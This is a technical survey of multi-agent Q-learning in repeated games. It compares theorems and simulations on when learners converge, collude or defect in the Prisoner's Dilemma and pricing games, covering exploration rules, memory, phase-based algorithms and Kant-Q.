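When both firms explored at random, the slowest parameter settings that produced a result took an average of 6.1 billion units, and 7 per cent of the settings produced no result within the computing limit. When at least one firm never tried unprofitable prices, no setting took more than about 140,000 units. This comparison is the best evidence that exploring unprofitable actions causes the delay, because the two cases differ only in which actions the firms explore.

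The fitted walk closely reproduces the simulated times. Its length depends on α(1 − γ), the rate at which the greedy action's estimate approaches its long-run value. The balance of forward and backward steps depends on αγ. A higher γ makes the walk longer and backward steps more likely. With the fitted coefficients and α = 0.1, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected time from about 2,700 units to nearly 10¹⁸, or more than 20,000 years at a million units per second.

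Lowering α makes the walk longer but backward steps less likely, so it can slow or speed up convergence. At γ = 0.75, lowering α first raised the simulated convergence time, then sharply reduced it, then raised it again.

Xu and Zhao also use the walk to explain why Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learners bid competitively when the winner pays the second-highest bid but not when the winner pays its own bid. In Xu and Zhao's theory, both formats lead to the same equilibrium, but learners take far longer to reach it when the winner pays its own bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz attributed the difference to the incentive to switch to nearby bids. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, however, convergence remained feasible when bidders explored only their best replies, and became prohibitively slow once they could also try higher bids.

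### When every estimate moves in every round

Xu and Zhao show in Proposition 3 that synchronous learners in their class of games end up in the Nash state from any starting values, even without exploration. The proof by Asker and colleagues had left open whether such learners converge.

The proof rules out any lasting pattern of play whose highest action is above the Nash action. Against every action in such a pattern, the best reply to the highest action does at least as well as the highest action, and sometimes strictly better. Since all estimates move at the same rate, the estimate for the best reply eventually overtakes the estimate for the highest action. Both players then abandon the highest action, and the same argument applies to the next one down.

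The proposition doesn't cover the price grid that Asker and colleagues used. When both firms charge 2.13 on that grid, each earns about 0.065, and a firm that undercut to 2.03 would earn only 0.028. This violates the assumption that some lower price is always more profitable, which is why their game has a second equilibrium.

### Testing the fluid predictions

Xu and Zhao also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma of Banchio and Mantegazza with other parameter values. They measured how often cooperation was the greedy action in the last fifth of each run. The runs lasted 500/(αε) rounds, which is 100,000 at the original settings and a billion or more at ε = 10⁻⁵.

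| Change | Held fixed | Fluid prediction for equal starts | Simulated result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ | α = 0.05, γ = 0.99 | More cooperation, starting from g just above 1 | Less cooperation for g up to 1.6, and none below about 1.6 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.01 | α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 | No change | Much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 |
| α from 0.05 to 0.005 | γ = 0.99, ε = 10⁻⁵ | A closer match to the theory | Cooperation only for g above about 1.8 |

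The first and third changes had the opposite effect from the one predicted. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the difference between average and actual steps. The fluid path from equal starts omits the differences that develop between two random learners. Their Q-values may stay close for a long time, but once these differences lead them to mutual defection, they rarely leave it.

The third test is weaker evidence against the fluid theory than it appears. The approximation averages over many exploratory tries, so a player has to make many of them in the roughly 1/α rounds its Q-values take to change noticeably. At α = 0.005 that is 200 rounds, but at ε = 10⁻⁵ a player tries its non-greedy action on average only once every 200,000 rounds. The Q-values settle between tries, so even the smaller α is far from the fluid limit. Lowering α while keeping ε at 0.1 would be a more direct test.

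The second test is harder to explain away, because it uses the α and ε of the original simulations.

With ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the learners eventually converged to mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator yields 3.87 instead of 3.74. The time to convergence rises steeply with g because the gain from defecting shrinks, which makes trying D more like trying an unprofitable price. Trying D then raises its estimated value mainly through the future term and adds little information about the advantage of defecting.

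### What each theorem covers

The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because they describe different limits.

| | Banchio and Mantegazza | Xu and Zhao |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | Goes to zero | Fixed |
| Exploration rate | Fixed | Goes to zero |
| Time horizon for random learners | Finite, and only between switches of a greedy action | Unlimited |
| Starting values in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Equal for both players | Any |
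| Outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Tie or defection below the threshold for ε, defection above it | Defection in almost all rounds |

Neither theory covers two learners that keep a learning rate of α = 0.05 and an exploration rate of ε = 0.1 forever. Their Markov chain has a stationary distribution, but neither theory determines what share of the time they spend cooperating or defecting.

A rough calculation shows that behaviour at ε = 0.1 may be far from the limit in Theorem 1. Suppose that a single joint deviation moves the learners out of the Nash state, and that they take 1,000/ε rounds on average to return. At ε = 10⁻⁵, they leave about once in 40 billion rounds and return within about 100 million, so they spend 0.25 per cent of their time away. At ε = 0.1, they leave after about 400 rounds and take about 10,000 to return, so they spend 96 per cent of their time away. Changing only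 the exploration rate can therefore turn a mostly competitive game into a mostly collusive one.

By the late-times definition, these learners never learn any action, because their rankings never become permanent. D does meet the weaker criterion of stochastic stability, since the share of rounds in which it is the greedy action goes to 1 as ε goes to zero.

### Softmax can select the other outcome

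Theorem 1 applies to exploration rules that give every non-greedy action a probability within a constant factor of ε. Softmax exploration does not qualify, because it makes actions with lower Q-values less likely.

Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a closed-form condition on the learning rate and payoffs that determines whether learners end up cooperating or defecting as they stop experimenting. Xu and Zhao say this work assumes γ = 0 and extends an analysis by Waltman and Kaymak, who considered only a learning rate of 1. Theorem 1 implies that only defection survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma under epsilon-greedy exploration, for any fixed α. Xu and Zhao report that Dolgopolov showed that with softmax exploration, mutual cooperation is stochastically stable under some conditions.

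A calculation for g = 1.8, γ = 0 and α = 0.05 shows how this can happen. At the Nash state, Q(D) is 2 and Q(C) is 1.8, a gap of 0.2. When the players move to lasting cooperation, Q(C) rises to 3.6 while Q(D) stays at 2, so the gap becomes 1.6. At a low temperature T, a player tries an action whose Q-value is lower by Δ with probability of about e^(−Δ/T). At T = 0.05, the player tries the lower-valued action once in 56 rounds when the gap is 0.2, and once in about 80 trillion rounds when it is 1.6.

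To leave defection, both players have to cooperate in about three successive rounds. The gap shrinks each time, and the six gaps, one per player per round, add up to only 0.67. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of about e^(−0.67/T), whereas even the first try of D from the cooperative state has a probability of only e^(−1.6/T). As T goes to zero, leaving defection becomes infinitely more likely than leaving cooperation, so the players spend almost all their time cooperating.

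At g = 1.2, by contrast, the gap is 0.8 at the Nash state and at most 0.4 in any cooperative state, so cooperation is easier to leave and defection survives.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) links epsilon-greedy choice to trembling-hand perfection, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes. It links softmax to properness, a refinement that also assumes players make worse mistakes less often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both refinements select mutual defection. Softmax learners can still end up cooperating because they estimate the loss from a mistake using their own Q-values. In the cooperative state above, a player values defection at 2, although trying it would pay 3.8.

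## Time shares instead of convergence: learners that remember the last round

So far, the learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma could not make their cooperation depend on the other player's last action. Now suppose Alice and Bob each remember the last round. The state is then the previous pair of actions, and each player has eight Q-values, one for each of the two actions in each of the four states. A greedy strategy consists of one action per state, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 16² = 256 strategy profiles.

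Meylahn and Schäfer study such learners with constant α and ε. Chance keeps reversing the players' rankings, as it does without memory, so the learners keep moving between profiles. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure a profile's occupation time, the fraction of rounds in which the players' greedy strategies form that profile. Exploratory rounds count too, so two constant defectors still occupy the defection profile when one of them cooperates while exploring.

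### Strategies that survive accidents

Only the first three strategies in the table can form an equilibrium when both players use them. The other two often appear in simulations. The last column gives the share of rounds in which both players would cooperate if they kept the strategy at ε = 0.1. These shares follow from the strategies and are not in the paper.

| Strategy | After both defected | After one defected | After both cooperated | Mutual cooperation |
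| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant defection | D | D | D | 0.25% |
| Grim trigger | D | D | C | 2.5% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | C | 82% |
| Anti-grim trigger | C | D | D | 43% |
| Constant cooperation | C | C | C | 90% |

Under grim trigger, players cooperate until one accidentally defects. They resume cooperating only when both happen to explore in the same round, which has a probability of 1 in 400. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again.

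Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, is not an equilibrium. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, the best reply to it is to always cooperate if the player values the future enough, and to always defect otherwise.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that noise can help Expected SARSA learners with the same one-round memory reach win-stay, lose-shift. When they replaced random updates with averages, at most 40 to 50 per cent of random starting points led to this strategy. With noisy updates from finite batches of experience, the share rose to over 80 per cent. They suspected that noise dislodged the learners more easily from the other equilibria, an idea that Meylahn and Schäfer develop.

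### Returning forever, in unknown proportions

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the learners return infinitely often to every profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to some strategy of the other player, even if the other player is not using that strategy at the time.

The proof relies on exploration. Each player takes each action with probability at least ε/2, so any sequence of K rounds has probability at least (ε/2)^(2K). (The paper prints ε^(2K), but the argument works with either bound.) In some of these sequences, Bob plays as if following a given strategy, and Alice faces what looks like a stationary problem. A known error bound for Q-learning with constant steps shows that, for small α and large K, she then has a positive chance of learning the best response. The same holds for Bob. This chance never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever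 the Q-values at the start of the K rounds, so each player learns the best response in infinitely many blocks of K rounds.

The theorem does not determine how much time the learners spend in each profile. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, for small α, the share of time spent in each profile converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting values. Their suggested proof requires the strong Feller property, meaning that the probability of landing in any given set of Q-values changes continuously with the current Q-values. They leave open whether this property holds. It appears to fail here because a round has only four possible outcomes and so leads to one of four points. A tiny change in the current Q-values can push one of these points across the edge of a set, which makes the probability of landing in that set jump. The conjecture could still be true, but it would need a different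 proof.

For a single learner that gathers data with a fixed policy, *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* proves that a unique long-run distribution exists if α is small. Because the policy is fixed, two copies of the learner with different Q-values can process the same data, but two copies of Alice and Bob would soon choose different actions and collect different data. For memoryless learners, Xu and Zhao avoid some of the resulting difficulties by restricting the Q-values to a finite grid.

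### When win-stay, lose-shift should outlast defection

Meylahn and Schäfer predict which equilibrium takes up more time by comparing the gaps between the two actions' Q-values. The players leave an equilibrium when the ranking of these Q-values flips in some state, which is most likely where the gap is smallest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore predict that cooperation dominates if the smallest gap is larger under win-stay, lose-shift than under constant defection.

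The payoffs are T = 1 for defecting alone, R = 0.8 for mutual cooperation, P = 0.1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone, and the exploration rate is ε = 0.1.

Under constant defection the gap is the same in all four states. Defecting instead of cooperating gains 0.1 if the other player defects and 0.2 if the other player cooperates by accident, so the gap is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.105. Future rewards do not affect the gap, because the other player ignores what happened.

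Under win-stay, lose-shift the smallest gap occurs after matching actions, when both players should cooperate. Cooperating then costs Alice 0.195 at once. But it raises the probability that the two actions match again from 0.05 to 0.95. Starting the next round after a match is worth 0.615 more than starting it after a mismatch, because the players then aim for mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. The gap is therefore

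−0.195 + γ × 0.9 × 0.615.

It is positive, which makes win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium, if γ is above 0.35. It exceeds the defection gap of 0.105 if γ is above 0.54. In general, the critical discount factor is

γᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / { (1 − ε) [ 2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T) ] }.

More exploration raises both thresholds. With the same payoffs they are:

| ε | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if γ exceeds | Its smallest gap is the larger one if γ exceeds |
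| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

In the earlier one-parameter game with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the critical value is only 0.31. At γ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 0.95 under win-stay, lose-shift and 0.2 under defection. Memory thus lets cooperation yield more than defection instead of only tying with it. But when g is below about 1.56, no discount factor is high enough for this, although the memoryless tie exists for any g above 1.105.

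### Testing the prediction

Meylahn and Schäfer first looked for settings at which 200 million rounds are enough for the starting values to stop mattering. They ran each setting from ten starts: all Q-values at the maximum, all at the minimum, the exact values of each of the three equilibria, and five random draws. A setting passed if every occupation time differed by less than five percentage points between any two starts. Settings with small α and ε failed because the learners changed profiles too rarely.

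The main test therefore used values of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for α and ε, with γ between 0.55 and 0.85. With 380 pairs of R and P, this gave 13,680 parameter settings, each again run from ten starts for 200 million rounds. On average, both players used the same one of the five strategies in the first table 77 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on α and ε, and grim trigger hardly ever appeared.

A setting counted as cooperative if constant cooperation, anti-grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift together took up more than half of the time spent in the five profiles. Meylahn and Schäfer scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual cases that were predicted correctly. Always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5, and a perfect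 rule scores 1. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and moving the boundary in any direction lowered the score. When α and ε were both 0.025, outside the range where the starts stop mattering, the score fell to 0.82.

This way of counting overstates cooperation, since two anti-grim players both cooperate in only 43 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer also scored the formula on the actions themselves. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection filled less than half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation filled at least half. Near the boundary, only one player cooperates in many of the rounds. The formula is therefore better at locating where mutual defection stops filling most rounds than where mutual cooperation starts to.

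The recurrence theorem gives these simulations little support. Its proof puts an explicit limit on the learning rate α, which is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the example payoffs with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.8. The simulations used learning rates millions of times larger. Staying within the limit is sufficient but not necessary, so the learners may well behave as the theorem describes, but the evidence for that comes from the simulations.

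### What the gaps leave out

How long an equilibrium lasts depends on the noise in the Q-values as well as on the gap. Meylahn and Schäfer ignore the noise, arguing that ε is the same in every equilibrium, though they concede that the noise also depends on payoffs.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* considers a memoryless learner that plays a Stag Hunt against a copy of itself and updates after batches of B rounds. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this game. With payoffs R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 and rare exploration, the payoff gap between the two actions is 2 under cooperation and 1 under defection. The time the learner takes to leave cooperation grows roughly as e^(4B/α), and the time it takes to leave defection as e^(B/(16α)). The first exponent is 64 times the second. The squares of the gaps account for only a factor of 4, and the noise accounts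 for the remaining factor of 16.

The formula for γᶜ also contains no α and leaves out the time learners may spend in any of the other profiles as they move between equilibria. It gives a straight line in a plot of R against P, whereas the simulated boundary bends, especially at high γ. Nobody has tested the formula in these simulations at Alice and Bob's original settings of α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9.

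Memory also matters as exploration goes to zero, a limit in which epsilon-greedy learners without memory end up defecting. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies stochastic stability to learners with finite recall and finds that longer recall promotes collusion. It also gives conditions under which symmetric firms' joint profits come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

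### Learners that stay where they start

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learners can still converge if their step sizes shrink. Their result is a learning version of the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs above the level each player can guarantee. In the game with g = 1.8 that level is 2, so the theorem covers payoffs of 3.6 for each player, but also 3.7 for Alice and 2.5 for Bob.

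For any such payoffs, there is a recall length and a strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates does worse) with payoffs close to them. If the learners start with Q-values near those of the equilibrium, then with high probability their greedy strategies never change. This requires a small c, where c/n is the learning rate on the nth try of an action in a state.

In the proof, exploration also fades, because each player deviates in round t with probability c/t. The deviations never stop, but they become so rare that two are unlikely ever to fall within the same short series of visits to a state. A single deviation cannot reverse a ranking once the learner has visited the state often enough. With a constant ε, clusters of deviations would recur forever, and with a constant α each cluster would move the Q-values as far as the first did.

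When c is small, the convergence result is more about whether learners stay at an equilibrium than whether they find one. At c = 0.01, two players together deviate an expected 0.29 times in the first million rounds. The result also applies to constant defection, which is a strict equilibrium too, and it does not show how learners would get near either equilibrium.

### From defection to cooperation in self-play

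Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, do follow learners from one strategy to another. They simplify the problem by giving both players the same Q-table. The steps are easiest to see without exploration. Take g = 1.8, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1, and let the players start by defecting, with these Q-values:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
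| --- | --- | --- |
| After both defected | 6 | 7 |
| After both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

1. Mutual defection is worth only 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so the 7 falls. After 17 rounds it is below 6, and the players try cooperating after mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between the two. This is the anti-grim strategy from the first table, which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift.
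3. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only 6.5 under this alternation, so the 8.5 falls too. It drops below 8 in round 21, and from round 22 on the players cooperate every time.

The numbers are a worked example of the theorem, which requires optimistic starting values in certain ranges. Another theorem allows exploration and shows that, if α and ε are small enough, the learner reaches either the win-stay, lose-shift policy or the lose-shift policy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Bertrand and colleagues name the shared table as the main limitation of their proof. Two separate learners can become unsynchronized, and Bertrand and colleagues expect that case to require an analysis of the long-run distribution.

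These results are compatible because they concern different questions about time. With the payoffs of the earlier example and γ = 0.4, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for small ε, but its smallest gap is narrower than defection's. A self-play learner with well-chosen starting values can then reach cooperation quickly, as Bertrand and colleagues prove. If two learners start near win-stay, lose-shift and shrink their steps and exploration as Askenazi-Golan and colleagues require, they will probably keep it forever. If they instead hold α and ε constant, the formula of Meylahn and Schäfer predicts that they will repeatedly leave it and spend most of their time defecting.

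## Holding opponents still while exploration continues

Alice misjudges defection because Bob changes his behaviour between the times she tries C and the times she tries D. If both kept their policies fixed for long enough, each would face a stationary problem and could learn the value of the action they rarely try, even with a fixed ε. They could then revise their policies and repeat the process. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) built an algorithm on this idea in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* and proved that it converges in a large class of games.

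### Exploration phases

The algorithm divides time into exploration phases. In each phase, every agent has a baseline policy that assigns one action to each state, and it follows these steps:

1. In every round, the agent explores with probability ε and otherwise plays its baseline action.
2. It applies the usual Q-learning update to the action it has just played. The learning rate depends on how often it has tried that action in that state during the current phase, so the rate starts high again in every phase.
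3. When the phase ends, it checks whether its baseline action in each state has a Q-value within a small tolerance of the highest. If so, it keeps the baseline.
4. If not, it still keeps the baseline with probability λ, called inertia. Otherwise it switches to a randomly chosen policy that passes the test.
5. It resets its Q-values to some point in a bounded range and begins the next phase.

An ordinary Q-learner changes its play as soon as two Q-values cross. Here the players can change their play only when the phase ends, so Alice compares C and D against the same behaviour by Bob. In the memoryless Prisoner's Dilemma, she finds D better by 2 − g whatever Bob's baseline is, as she would with counterfactual updates. The cooperative tie disappears, and both players learn to defect.

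The phases have to be long because Alice rarely tries one of her actions. Take g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, with no future term and learning rates of 1/n, so that each Q-value is an average of the payoffs in that phase. While Bob mostly cooperates, phases of 100 rounds leave Alice with the wrong ranking about one time in six. With 700 rounds, she gets it wrong about one time in a hundred. (These estimates are not from the paper.)

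Inertia keeps agents from always switching at the same time. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, one keeping left and the other right. Each would do better by switching sides alone, but if both switch, they remain mismatched. With λ = 0.5, exactly one of them switches in half of the phases, so the mismatch lasts two phases on average.

### Best-response graphs and convergence

The class of games can be described with a best-response graph, in which each node is a combination of policies, one per player. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player who is not playing a best response can get there by switching to one. An equilibrium is a node with no outgoing arrows. The game is weakly acyclic if every node has a path to an equilibrium, even if the graph also contains cycles.

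The Prisoner's Dilemma and games in which all players share the same payoff are weakly acyclic. Matching Pennies and Spoiled Child are not, because their only equilibria are mixed and the graph contains only fixed assignments of actions to states.

Arslan and Yüksel prove three convergence results for weakly acyclic games. If all phases are long enough, the baselines form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired in every sufficiently late phase. If the phase lengths grow without limit, this probability tends to 1. If they grow fast enough, the baselines settle permanently on one equilibrium with probability 1. The results require that every state be reachable from every other, and that ε and the tolerance be positive but small.

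With phases of fixed length, an unlucky run of payoffs can still make an agent leave an equilibrium. Lengthening the phases prevents this in the long run, but the agents then take longer and longer to respond to changes in their environment.

The experiment in the paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Before each round, both players receive a signal of whether they both cooperated in the previous round, and the signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the players are patient enough and the signal is accurate enough, there are two equilibria. In one, both players cooperate only after a signal of mutual cooperation, and in the other they always defect. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the learners made 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting pairs. Arslan and Yüksel compared them with an ideal process in which the players know their best responses exactly:

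| Rounds per phase | Policies at an equilibrium | Same policies as the ideal process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 1,000 rounds per phase, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium, but about 30 per cent of the time it differed from the one the ideal process had reached. Small estimation errors early in a run can therefore determine whether the learners cooperate or defect, even when the errors do not prevent convergence.

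### Including exploration in the equilibrium

These equilibria are defined as if nobody explores, although the agents always do, so ε has to be small. Otherwise, exploration could change which policy is a best response. Martucci and colleagues remove this restriction in an algorithm, Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA, by defining equilibrium for agents that keep exploring.

A policy is an ε-greedy best response if no other ε-greedy policy with the same ε has a higher expected discounted payoff from any state, given what the other players do. In an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium, every player uses such a best response. The nodes of the corresponding graph are ε-greedy policies.

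In a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, ε can change which strategies are equilibria. Suppose the players know only whether both cooperated in the last round, and the payoffs are T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.2 and S = 0. By the formulas of Martucci and colleagues, grim trigger is an equilibrium at ε = 0.1 if γ is between about 0.43 and 0.99. At ε = 0.2 the lower limit rises to 0.49, so at γ = 0.45 the extra exploration removes the cooperative equilibrium. Above the upper limit, a very patient player facing grim trigger would cooperate even after a defection, in the hope of restarting mutual cooperation, so grim trigger is not an equilibrium there either and only constant defection remains.

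In the algorithm, each agent keeps two tables of Q-values. The acting table determines its ε-greedy policy and stays fixed throughout a batch of K rounds. Meanwhile the agent learns a valuation table with Expected SARSA, which allows for its future exploration. At the end of the batch, with probability 1 − λ, the agent moves its acting table part of the way towards the valuation table:

Q_acting ← (1 − κ) Q_acting + κ Q_valuation.

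The policy learning rate κ lies between 0 and 1. The agent then copies the acting table into the valuation table, restarts its learning rates and begins the next batch.

The convergence theorem covers any fixed ε, κ and λ strictly between 0 and 1. It assumes that the game is weakly acyclic in the ε-greedy sense, that players can get from any state to any other, and that no two actions in a state have exactly the same value against any of the opponents' policies. The learning rates within a batch must also meet the classical conditions. Then, for any η above 0, if the batches are large enough, the agents are at an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − η in all sufficiently late batches.

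Exploration doesn't need to decay because the agents estimate the values of the policies they will use. Within a batch, each agent's estimates approach the values of the best policy that explores at rate ε, which is also the policy the equilibrium requires. In the earlier SARSA result for persistent exploration, the agent keeps exploring but eventually stops learning from it. Restarting the learning rates avoids this problem.

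### Slow revision and the choice of equilibrium

Soft updates slow revision further. Suppose Alice's acting Q-values are 36 for C and 30 for D. In the memoryless game with g = 1.8, D is always ahead by 0.2 in a perfectly accurate valuation table. At κ = 0.1, Alice needs 33 updates before D overtakes C in her acting table. If Bob starts with the same values and λ is 0.5, both have switched after about 70 batches on average.

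The proof allows for a much slower route, in which one agent makes all its updates in successive batches while the other makes none. In this example, the probability of two such sequences in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁰. The proof requires batches so long that estimation errors are even rarer than this, so it doesn't help in choosing a practical batch size.

The learning rates within a batch matter too. The printed algorithm uses a rate of 1/(n + 1) after n tries. In a one-state problem with γ = 0.9, it takes more than ten billion updates at this rate to reduce an error shared by all the Q-values to a tenth of its size. It takes about 150 with n^(−0.51), the rate Arslan and Yüksel used in their experiment. The theorem allows either rate. A shared error cannot change the ranking of actions in a one-state game, but errors that differ between states can.

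The policy learning rate also affects which equilibrium the agents reach, although it does not change the best-response graph. If one player in the two-state game always defects and the other uses grim trigger, each player's best response is to copy the other's current strategy. With full updates (κ = 1) and exact values, the two equilibria are equally likely. With very small κ and λ, the outcome depends on which player's ranking changes first, usually the one moving towards a larger gap.

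For the payoffs above, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the defector's values after mutual cooperation move towards a gap of 4.2 in favour of cooperating, while the grim-trigger player's move towards a gap of only 0.2 in favour of defecting. The formula of Martucci and colleagues gives a 98 per cent chance that the learners end up at grim trigger, assuming uniformly random starting values within these two strategies. At γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the chance is only 2 per cent.

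With full updates, the learners settle on grim trigger from a quarter of all starting values. Soft updates can change this share to anything between 1/16 and 3/4, and in one simulated setting it rose to about 0.6. These simulations used exact values instead of finite batches, so they do not show how estimation noise would affect the result.

### Agents without a common clock

Phase methods don't require agents to observe one another's actions, but the agents have to revise their policies at the same times. Competing sellers may have no way to arrange this. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, objects that an earlier scheme with coordinated exploration requires players to communicate. In his alternative, which has no phases, agents reinforce the actions they choose, but less strongly when the payoff falls below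 a running average of past payoffs.

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) keeps the phases but lets their lengths differ between agents, so Bob may change his policy in the middle of one of Alice's phases. If she has tried D 50 times before the change and 50 times after it, a learning rate of 1/n leaves half the weight in her estimate on outdated payoffs. The algorithm therefore uses a constant learning rate. At α = 0.05, the outdated share would be only 8 per cent, but noise would no longer average out completely.

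Coordinated phases do not guarantee a good equilibrium either. For teams whose agents share the same payoff, *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) has agents occasionally experiment with entire policies. If these experiments are rare enough, the idealised version of the algorithm spends nearly all its time at policies that are best for the team.

### Exploring together

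With a shared random seed, agents can coordinate their exploratory moves as well. Kant-Q, an algorithm by Bharadwaj and colleagues, does this in symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and swapping their roles only swaps their payoffs. For each state and action, an agent estimates the value of everyone playing that action. After each round, it learns its own payoff and whether all agents chose the same action. It updates the corresponding Q-value only if they did.

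The other agents therefore affect when Alice updates but not the expected target of the update. Under the classical conditions on learning rates, all agents' Q-values converge with probability 1 to the same limit. The greedy policy in that limit is a simple Kantian equilibrium, the common policy that each player would most like everyone to follow.

A Kantian equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, requires only that the players cannot gain by all switching together. At g = 1.8 and γ = 0.9, Kant-Q values joint cooperation at 36 and one round of joint defection at 34.4, so it learns to cooperate. Alice could earn 3.8 instead of 3.6 in a round by defecting alone, but she ignores payoffs from rounds in which the players' actions differ.

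If N agents with m actions explore independently, the probability that they all play a given action that none of them currently favours is (ε/m)^N. For two agents with two actions and ε = 0.1, this happens once in 400 rounds on average. For five agents with eight actions and ε = 0.5, it happens about once in a million visits to a state. With a shared seed, all agents draw the same random action in every training round, so each action comes up with probability 1/m however many agents there are.

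Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this in a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent requests one of eight catch sizes between 0 and 50 tons. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 20 tons per agent, unless overfishing has destroyed it. After a million training rounds, the agents fished greedily for up to 12 months:

| Agents | Method | Months of fishing | Catch per agent, tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
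| 5 | Kant-Q, shared seed | 12 | 120 |
| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 |
| 5 | Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared seed | 12 | 120 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1 | 20 |
| 200 | Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kant-Q learned to cooperate even when the agents explored independently. With two agents, two actions and ε = 0.5, both agents still choose the same unfavoured action once in 16 visits on average.

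The agents have to agree on the seed in advance. Under the shared method, they play at random throughout training and stop exploring afterwards. Kant-Q also depends on everyone using it. If Bob always defects, Alice never updates her value for joint cooperation, so an initial overestimate can keep her cooperating indefinitely. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest it mainly for copies of the same AI system, which could share a seed and would naturally face symmetric games.

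### When agents barely affect one another

Agents may need neither inertia nor a shared seed if their actions have little effect on the environment they share. In *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) study agents that each observe only a signal from this environment and model that signal as if their actions did not affect it. At each step, every agent adopts its greedy policy, sets its model to the long-run signal frequencies under everyone's current policies, and updates its Q-values using that model.

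When the other agents change their policies, the signal frequencies change by an amount proportional to the strength of the coupling. This changes an agent's Q-values by at most a constant multiple of that amount divided by (1 − γ)². If the coupling is weak enough, the changes are too small to reverse the agent's ranking of actions. Once the rankings stop changing, so do the policies and the signal frequencies.

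The limit is an empirical evidence equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal under its model and the model matches the signals the agent receives. The theorem for greedy agents assumes that such an equilibrium exists and that the best action in it is strictly better than the rest. With softmax policies, weak enough coupling guarantees convergence to an approximate version of the equilibrium without this assumption.

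The updates are ordinary, but the agents receive exact signal frequencies, and obtaining these in practice would again require holding policies fixed for a long time. The agents also calculate the values of all actions from their models, so they need no ε-greedy exploration. The result therefore does not show that Alice and Bob could learn this way from their own noisy payoffs.

The proof doesn't give a simple numerical limit on the coupling. In an example with two agents and γ = 0.7, Hamed and colleagues combined an environment that responds to the agents' actions with one that does not. The policies converged when the responsive environment had a weight of 0.9, but the second agent's policy cycled when the weight was 1.
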